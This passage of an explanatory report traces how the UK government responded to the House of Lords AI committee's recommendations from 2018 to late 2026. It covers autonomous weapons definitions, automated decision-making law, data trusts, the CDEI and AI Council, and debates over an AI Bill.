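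In paragraph 99, the ministry said it had no plans to change the definition, noting that a group of government experts meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had not yet agreed on one. Without an agreement, the UK had no single world standard to copy, and waiting would have avoided changing the definition twice. But the ministry did not address the committee's point that the UK's own wording was one of the obstacles to agreement.

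Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, attacked this reasoning in November 2018. According to Hansard, he said that the experts had met again in August, failed to agree a definition and recommended only that they meet again the next year. He predicted that their discussion "will never end". He wanted the UK to lead negotiations towards continued human control over weapons, and thought that Parliament and the public, as well as experts, should help settle the definition. He slightly misdescribed the problem when he said that the UK treated "automatic" and "autonomous" as the same. As Lord Clement-Jones correctly said, the UK drew a distinction between automated and autonomous weapons that no other country shared. Lord Henley said that the government continued to "engage" on the subject and that he did not want to go much further.

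The government changed its position in its second reply to the Lords, in February 2021, saying it had accepted NATO's definitions of "autonomous" and "autonomy". Under these, a system counts as autonomous if it decides and acts for itself within set limits, even if it doesn't understand anyone's intent. This addressed much of the committee's complaint about autonomous systems in general, but the UK still had no operative definition of an autonomous weapon.

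Lord Browne had also asked for a full Lords inquiry into these weapons, and the House set one up in January 2023. In evidence published by Parliament, Professor Christian Enemark told the committee that the government seemed to feel a "discernible awkwardness" about the term and preferred to speak of AI-enabled weapons. The committee reported that December. According to *Proceed with caution* (2023), an article by the campaign group Drone Wars, the committee found the government's continued reliance on the UN experts "surprising", since a further year of talks had produced "no substantive results". Lord Browne had said something very similar five years earlier.

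The government welcomed the new report in its *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* but remained reluctant to adopt even a working definition of autonomous weapons. Peers were divided when they debated this in April 2024, as Computer Weekly reported in *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons*. Earl Attlee, a Conservative, defended the ministry, arguing that a definition might exclude developments nobody had anticipated (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate*, 2024). The old UK definition partly supports him, because it excluded a great deal. But a government can revise a definition, and without one it is hard to say which weapons its promises cover.

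### Requests that got no direct answer

Several of the government's replies are long but leave the recommendation unanswered. The committee wanted a challenge under the Industrial Strategy Challenge Fund, a public fund for research and development, to produce tools for testing whether training data represents the whole population. It wanted applications to open by spring 2019. The government accepted that biased data was a risk and promised to work with the Alan Turing Institute and recruit a more diverse workforce. A diverse team may notice more problems, but it still needs a way to test a dataset. Baroness Grender called the proposal "very simple and low-cost" and asked Lord Henley to look at it again, but he did not mention it in his speech.

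The committee knew that the number of "exceptional talent" visas would double to 2,000 a year, but judged this insufficient. It also wanted machine learning on the list of shortage occupations, because companies need competent developers as well as exceptional ones. The government's reply cited the increase to 2,000, and Lord Henley cited it again in November.

The request to replace EU research funding after Brexit also got no clear answer. Viscount Chandos complained that paragraph 53 of the reply "scatters numbers like confetti" without making clear whether the government would replace the funding. Lord Henley responded by citing the same paragraph and pointing to another £1.6 billion for research in the recent Budget, not all of it for AI. That was new money, but he did not say whether it would make up for the lost EU funding.

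The committee also worried that AI would overburden existing regulators, especially the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and wanted the National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, to advise on their resources. The government pointed to the fund for new regulatory approaches and to the budget of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), neither of which would pay for a regulator's ordinary work. It responded to the recommendation for annual reports to Parliament by offering only the Industrial Strategy's existing reporting arrangements.

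In its reply, the government gave no date for the health data framework that the committee wanted by the end of 2018, but it published a voluntary code of conduct for data-driven health technology that September. Lord Freyberg wanted the next version to be compulsory, and Lord Henley said that the government would consider how to enforce it.

The government ignored the proposal for a London summit and wrote instead about its new institutions and "global leadership". The UK hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four years after the committee's deadline. It dealt mainly with the safety of the most advanced models, whereas the committee had wanted a common ethical framework for AI in general.

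### Decisions made by machines

The government left businesses to decide whether to tell people about the use of AI. It also described existing legal protections, but made mistakes. In paragraph 12, for example, it wrote that a person notified of a fully automated decision required by law has 21 days to ask for a new one. The period was one month under section 14 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, as Parliament passed it.

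The 21-day figure came from an earlier version of the Bill. In Hansard's *Data Protection Bill [ Lords ] (Second sitting) Debate* (2018), Margot James moved a government amendment on 13 March to replace "21 days" with "1 month". She and Sam Gyimah sent the reply to the committee in June, presumably without anyone having checked the paragraph against the final Act.

Paragraph 11 also made the law sound stricter than it was. The government wrote that people should not be subject to harmful automated decisions "unless required by law". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that the UK was adopting, also allowed such decisions if the law merely authorised them, if they were necessary for a contract or if the person consented. An online loan application could fall under the contract exception.

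Parliament has since relaxed these rules in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose main provisions on this subject took full effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations may now generally let a machine alone make significant decisions about people if they give those people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. In a schedule to the Act, Parliament also provided for the removal of section 14, and with it the one-month period.

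The new duty to inform people is broader than the one in section 14, which applied only to decisions that the law required or authorised. It still falls short of what the committee wanted in 2018. According to the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the rules apply only where no human is meaningfully involved. If a bank employee properly reviews a computer's recommendation to refuse a loan and can change it, these rules do not require the bank to tell the customer about the computer. The committee's voluntary scheme could have covered that case.

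### The verdicts of November 2018

Lord Clement-Jones gave the government "a mixed scorecard" when he opened the debate. As positives, he listed its acceptance that public trust needs an ethical approach, its first steps in setting up the CDEI, its support for data portability, its recognition that the AI workforce needs to be diverse, and its commitment to a National Retraining Scheme. He also credited the Competition and Markets Authority with recognising the problem of data monopolies.

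Some of these marks were generous. The committee had asked for a review of how big technology companies use data. The authority was building a team of data scientists, but had said only that it was "actively exploring" where it could be most useful. The government had announced the retraining scheme before the committee reported, and it did not settle the committee's request that industry match the public money.

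But he called the Sector Deal "only a start towards a national policy framework" and asked when the AI Council would begin work. He thought the health department had given "only qualified acceptance" of the need for transparency, which was generous given the department's objections to recommendation 12. He found the education department defensive about apprenticeships and skills shortages, and doubted that it understood the need for creative and critical thinking. That doubt was a little harsh, since the government had stressed the place of the arts and humanities in schools. He criticised the Ministry of Defence most strongly, calling its definition "deeply worrying", especially as the UK appeared to be developing autonomous armed drones.

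Other peers were more critical. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a former trade union official, was grateful for most of the reply but complained that the government had dismissed the committee's concern about inequality in virtually two sentences. The response on inequality, paragraph 81, has three sentences, which cover skills, the remit of the Social Mobility Commission and the recruitment of its new chair. Lord Stevenson said that the government claimed to broadly accept the report's principles, but that there were "very few examples of actions" to put them into practice.

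Lord Henley spoke next and admitted he could not answer every point. He thought the government had "got five or six out of 10" for its reply, or perhaps a little more, because Lord Clement-Jones was "fairly generous".

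## What did the 2020 follow-up find, and what became of the promises?

After the November 2018 debate, no Lords committee was responsible for checking whether ministers kept their promises. The Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the House's other select committees, later created a procedure for following up the work of temporary committees. Lord Browne of Ladyton told the House that the AI report was the first to go through it (Hansard, 2022).

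The Senior Deputy Speaker, who chairs the Liaison Committee, wrote to the science minister on 27 February 2020 and received a reply on 16 September, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Committee* page. The pandemic presumably explains much of the delay. Lord Clement-Jones and other members of the original committee took part in the short inquiry that followed, and the Liaison Committee published *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency* on 18 December 2020.

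### The demands and the 2021 reply

The peers commended the government for setting up "a considered range of bodies" to advise it. Their main complaint was about co-ordination, which Lord Clement-Jones said "must start at the top" (UK Parliament, *No room for government complacency on artificial intelligence, says new Lords report*, 2020). They also thought people now broadly agreed on the ethics of AI, and that the government should turn to putting ethical principles into practice.

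The UK government replied on 22 February 2021 in a second Command Paper, *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Paragraph numbers below refer to the follow-up report.

| Paragraph | Demand | Answer in February 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–21 | Faster work on data trusts | Existing research, and a £2.6 million project on online harms | Partly met: more research and pilots |
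| 34 | National standards from the CDEI for developing and using AI | The CDEI's future role under review | Left under consideration |
| 46 | A training scheme for working alongside AI | General adult skills programmes | Replaced |
| 61 | An ICO training course for regulators by July 2021 | A group to study what regulators needed | Left under consideration |
| 72 | A Cabinet committee on AI and data | A question for any future AI strategy | Left under consideration; a Cabinet committee on AI announced in November 2026 |
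| 73 | A five-year AI strategy | Under consideration | Met in September 2021, with a ten-year strategy |
| 79 | A Chief Data Officer | Three new digital leaders | Replaced |

The government promised only that a sub-group led by the ICO would look at regulators' needs, which "may result" in a training course. Later evidence suggests that some regulators could have used one. In July 2023 the Committee on Standards in Public Life (CSPL), which advises the government on ethics in public bodies, asked 49 regulators how they had adapted to AI. According to CSPL's *Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, 25 replied, and only three had changed nothing. But one of the three, the Office of Rail and Road, blamed a lack of "in-house skills", and others said tight budgets limited them. Nearly half of the regulators did not reply, so the true situation may be worse.

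The peers had asked for a Chief Data Officer, one person to champion AI and the safe use of public data. The government instead created a Central Digital and Data Office, appointed its chair and executive director, and named a new head of the Government Digital Service. None of the three had quite the role the peers wanted.

The answer on co-ordination was even weaker. Ministers said that DCMS and the business department shared responsibility for AI policy, while the Government Digital Service, which answered to a third department, the Cabinet Office, handled the use of AI within government. They presented this as a benefit, although it was much the same arrangement that had confused Lord Stevenson in 2018.

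The government cited a World Economic Forum forecast that automation and AI would displace 75 million jobs worldwide between 2018 and 2022 but create 133 million. The forecast predated the pandemic, and by February 2021 more than half of the period it covered had passed. Other passages were out of date. In a document published on 22 February, the government wrote that a new visa route "will open on 20 February", but the route had opened a year earlier.

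The two sides did agree on regulation. The committee had opposed blanket AI-specific regulation in 2018, and the follow-up report concluded that cross-cutting regulation could not "currently" deal with the challenges of AI. The peers thought regulators who knew their own sectors were better placed to find the gaps.

### The debate of May 2022

The Lords debated the follow-up report on 25 May 2022, fifteen months after the government's answer. Lord Clement-Jones concluded that the evidence of success was "clearly mixed". He thought the objectives of the new National AI Strategy were "absolutely spot on" and praised the Office for AI for its work on the strategy. He regretted that the government had not agreed to a Cabinet committee and still wanted co-ordination "at the highest level".

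He said there had been "too little recent progress on data trusts" and asked for urgent guidance on their legal structures. He also pointed out that the public sector now had a standard for disclosing its use of algorithms but no way to enforce it. CSPL reported that in February 2024 ministers said they would make the standard compulsory for all government departments, and planned to extend it to the wider public sector over time.

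Research funding went less well than ministers expected. In the 2021 reply, they announced that the UK would join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. There was still no agreement in May 2022, when Lord Clement-Jones warned that the lack of one could have a "huge impact" on British research. The UK did not join until January 2024.

### Data trusts

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit organisation that promotes better use of data, ran the first government-backed pilots of data trusts and reported on them in spring 2019. The three pilots covered city services in Greenwich, the illegal wildlife trade and food waste. The ODI found plenty of interest in data trusts, but the lawyers who advised it thought trust law was a poor fit, and the pilots did not produce a single model that others could copy.

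The pilots also exposed confusion about what a data trust was. The Hall-Pesenti Review had described a repeatable set of agreements, while the ODI defined a data trust as a legal structure in which an independent steward looks after data and owes a duty to others. In paragraph 21 of the follow-up report, the peers asked ministers to build on the ODI's work and to deploy data trusts "as envisaged in the Hall-Pesenti Review", as if the two were the same.

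The AI Council then worked on legal research with the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies data and AI, and they published their findings in March 2021. They described three approaches: data trusts, co-operatives, and arrangements based on contracts or company law. This range was useful because different problems need different structures, but it also meant that the data trust, which ministers had promised in 2018 to "create", was now one option among several.

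Lord Parkinson of Whitley Bay, who answered for the government in May 2022, was more positive than Lord Clement-Jones. He said that data trusts were already being set up, and mentioned pilots by the University of Cambridge's Data Trusts Initiative on health data and data for communities. The Office for AI had also put more than £1 million into two research projects on data trusts and "data justice", partly to see whether data trusts could help protect the climate. These examples rather support Lord Clement-Jones, because four years after the reply the minister cited pilots and research but no working service from which a small company could obtain data.

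Data portability has gone further than data trusts. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* gave ministers powers to set up schemes like Open Banking in other markets, but it contains no similar framework for data trusts.

Concerns about public data have also changed. In 2018, the committee worried about whether patients and citizens would have a say. In June 2026, Baroness Uddin asked how the government would keep valuable public datasets under British law when American companies such as Palantir helped to run public services (Hansard, 2026).

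### The CDEI, the AI Council and the Office for AI

The CDEI began work in November 2018 without the statutory basis that ministers had called critical to its independence. It published a substantial review of bias in algorithmic decisions in late 2020 and later helped the Ministry of Defence write ethical principles for military AI.

The government was unsure what to do with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI). In the 2021 reply, when the centre was little more than two years old, ministers wrote that they were "considering" what its future functions should be. They used the same sentence to answer both the request for national standards and the section on regulation. Lord Clement-Jones repeated in May 2022 that the centre should have a statutory footing, but ministers never gave it one. They let its advisory board lapse in September 2023 and renamed the centre the Responsible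 Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024.

The new name reflected a change in the centre's role. In 2018, DCMS wanted it to find gaps in the rules and advise ministers on where to act. By the time of CSPL's review, the government described the centre's main role as developing tools that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. CSPL had recommended in 2020 that the CDEI guide regulators on AI, as the government then said it intended. The centre later gave regulators some support, but that was no longer its main purpose.

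The AI Council took longer to start. Ministers announced its members in May 2019, eleven months after they named Tabitha Goldstaub as chair. Its most important work was the AI Roadmap of January 2021, which called for a national AI strategy, better access to public data and more investment in skills. In the covering letter to the 2021 reply, ministers wrote that they were "considering" the Roadmap's recommendations, but also that they were working with the Council "to embed" them. The national strategy of September 2021 was probably the Council's main achievement, although the peers had also asked for a strategy. The government wound the Council up in 2023.

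The Office for AI moved that year into a new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and later lost its separate name. Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, reported in July 2026 that the new Prime Minister's administration was facing questions in the Lords about its decision to disband DSIT. By September, the AI minister was writing to MPs from the Cabinet Office.

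These bodies were easy to reorganise because none had a basis in law. Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, raised the same problem in June 2026 about the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests the most advanced models. He said a future government could "decide overnight to repurpose it or even shut it down", and proposed making it an independent statutory body. Ministers would then have to ask Parliament before making such changes, though a determined government with a majority in the Commons could still make them.

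### The AI code and the white paper

The government does not appear to have issued the general code of ethical conduct that the committee wanted. In its 2021 reply, it pointed to the Data Ethics Framework and a guide to using AI in the public sector, neither of which covered private companies. The Liaison Committee had already concluded that existing guidance was "not a foundation for a countrywide ethical framework". Lord McNally read that passage to the House in May 2022. The government published a voluntary code in January 2025, but it covered only the cyber security of AI.

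The closest substitute is a set of five principles in the AI regulation white paper of March 2023. In May 2022, Lord Parkinson had told peers that the government was still considering whether it needed any cross-cutting principles. Its eventual list overlaps only partly with the committee's:

| Committee's principle (2018) | Closest principle in the white paper (2023) |
|---|---|
| Development for the common good and benefit of humanity | None |
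| Intelligibility and fairness | Appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness |
| No use of AI to diminish data rights or privacy | Fairness, in part, since it covers people's legal rights |
| A right to education for life alongside AI | None |
| No autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people | Safety, security and robustness, in part |
| None | Accountability and governance |
| None | Contestability and redress |

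The committee focused mostly on what AI should be for and what it should never do, while the white paper dealt more with how a system should work and who should answer for it. This made the white paper less ambitious but in some ways more practical. For example, someone refused a loan by a computer could use a right to contest the decision, but would gain little from a statement that AI should benefit humanity.

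The principles also had different audiences. The committee wrote its principles for companies and public bodies to adopt, while the government addressed its own to existing regulators, who were to interpret them within their fields and at first had no legal duty to apply them. A company could therefore face different interpretations from different regulators, or none if no regulator covered its activity.

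### Legislation by late 2026

Labour came to power in July 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It had not introduced them by June 2026, when the Lords debated whether the UK needed a cross-sector AI Bill. Lord Clement-Jones described the commitment as "abandoned without explanation" and supported a cross-sector framework.

That differed considerably from his committee's position in 2018, but the technology had changed too. The committee had considered only narrow systems, which a medical or financial regulator could examine in its own field. A general-purpose model can write software, give medical advice and help with a cyber-attack, and some of its risks arise before anyone uses it for a particular purpose.

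Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister, defended regulating most AI "at the point of use". She argued that regulators understand their sectors and the particular risks to consumers and competition there. Her argument is good where a competent regulator exists. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative who had served on the original committee, asked what happens where there isn't one. He had already given the example of software rejecting young people for jobs without their knowledge.

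Peers drew opposite conclusions from Claude Mythos, a model that its developer, Anthropic, had not released to the public because of its dangerous capabilities. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer, said a more profit-driven company might not be so careful. Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative, thought Anthropic's decision to let the AI Security Institute test the model showed that companies had commercial reasons to take safety seriously. He also feared that regulation would favour large companies that could afford compliance departments. Lord Watson's point about safety was stronger, because one company's caution does not require its competitors to be careful.

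Two parliamentary committees added to the pressure that autumn. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which called for an AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. The committee found the existing law "patchy and confused" and wanted to stop developers passing liability to the often weaker organisations that use their systems. In November, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of statutory powers to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop".

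The government's position became less settled over the same months. In September a spokesperson said that ministers should not assume the existing framework "will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the Commons business committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". But in a written answer on 28 September, Lord Wood of Anfield repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

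Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that in October ministers also sought some powers through a bill on another subject, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Their proposed new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Parliament had not passed the Bill by the end of November.

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the Commons Liaison Committee that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". According to the House of Commons Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026), the AI Security Institute had warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, almost six years after the Lords had asked for one. He also proposed four international "guardrails", set out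 in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026): human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. The last is close to the first of the Lords committee's five principles.

Burnham hopes that the G20 will agree to these guardrails at its summit in November 2027. When asked about an AI Bill, he indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the cyber security Bill did not fully deal with AI's wider problems, but the government had set no timetable for a separate AI Bill.
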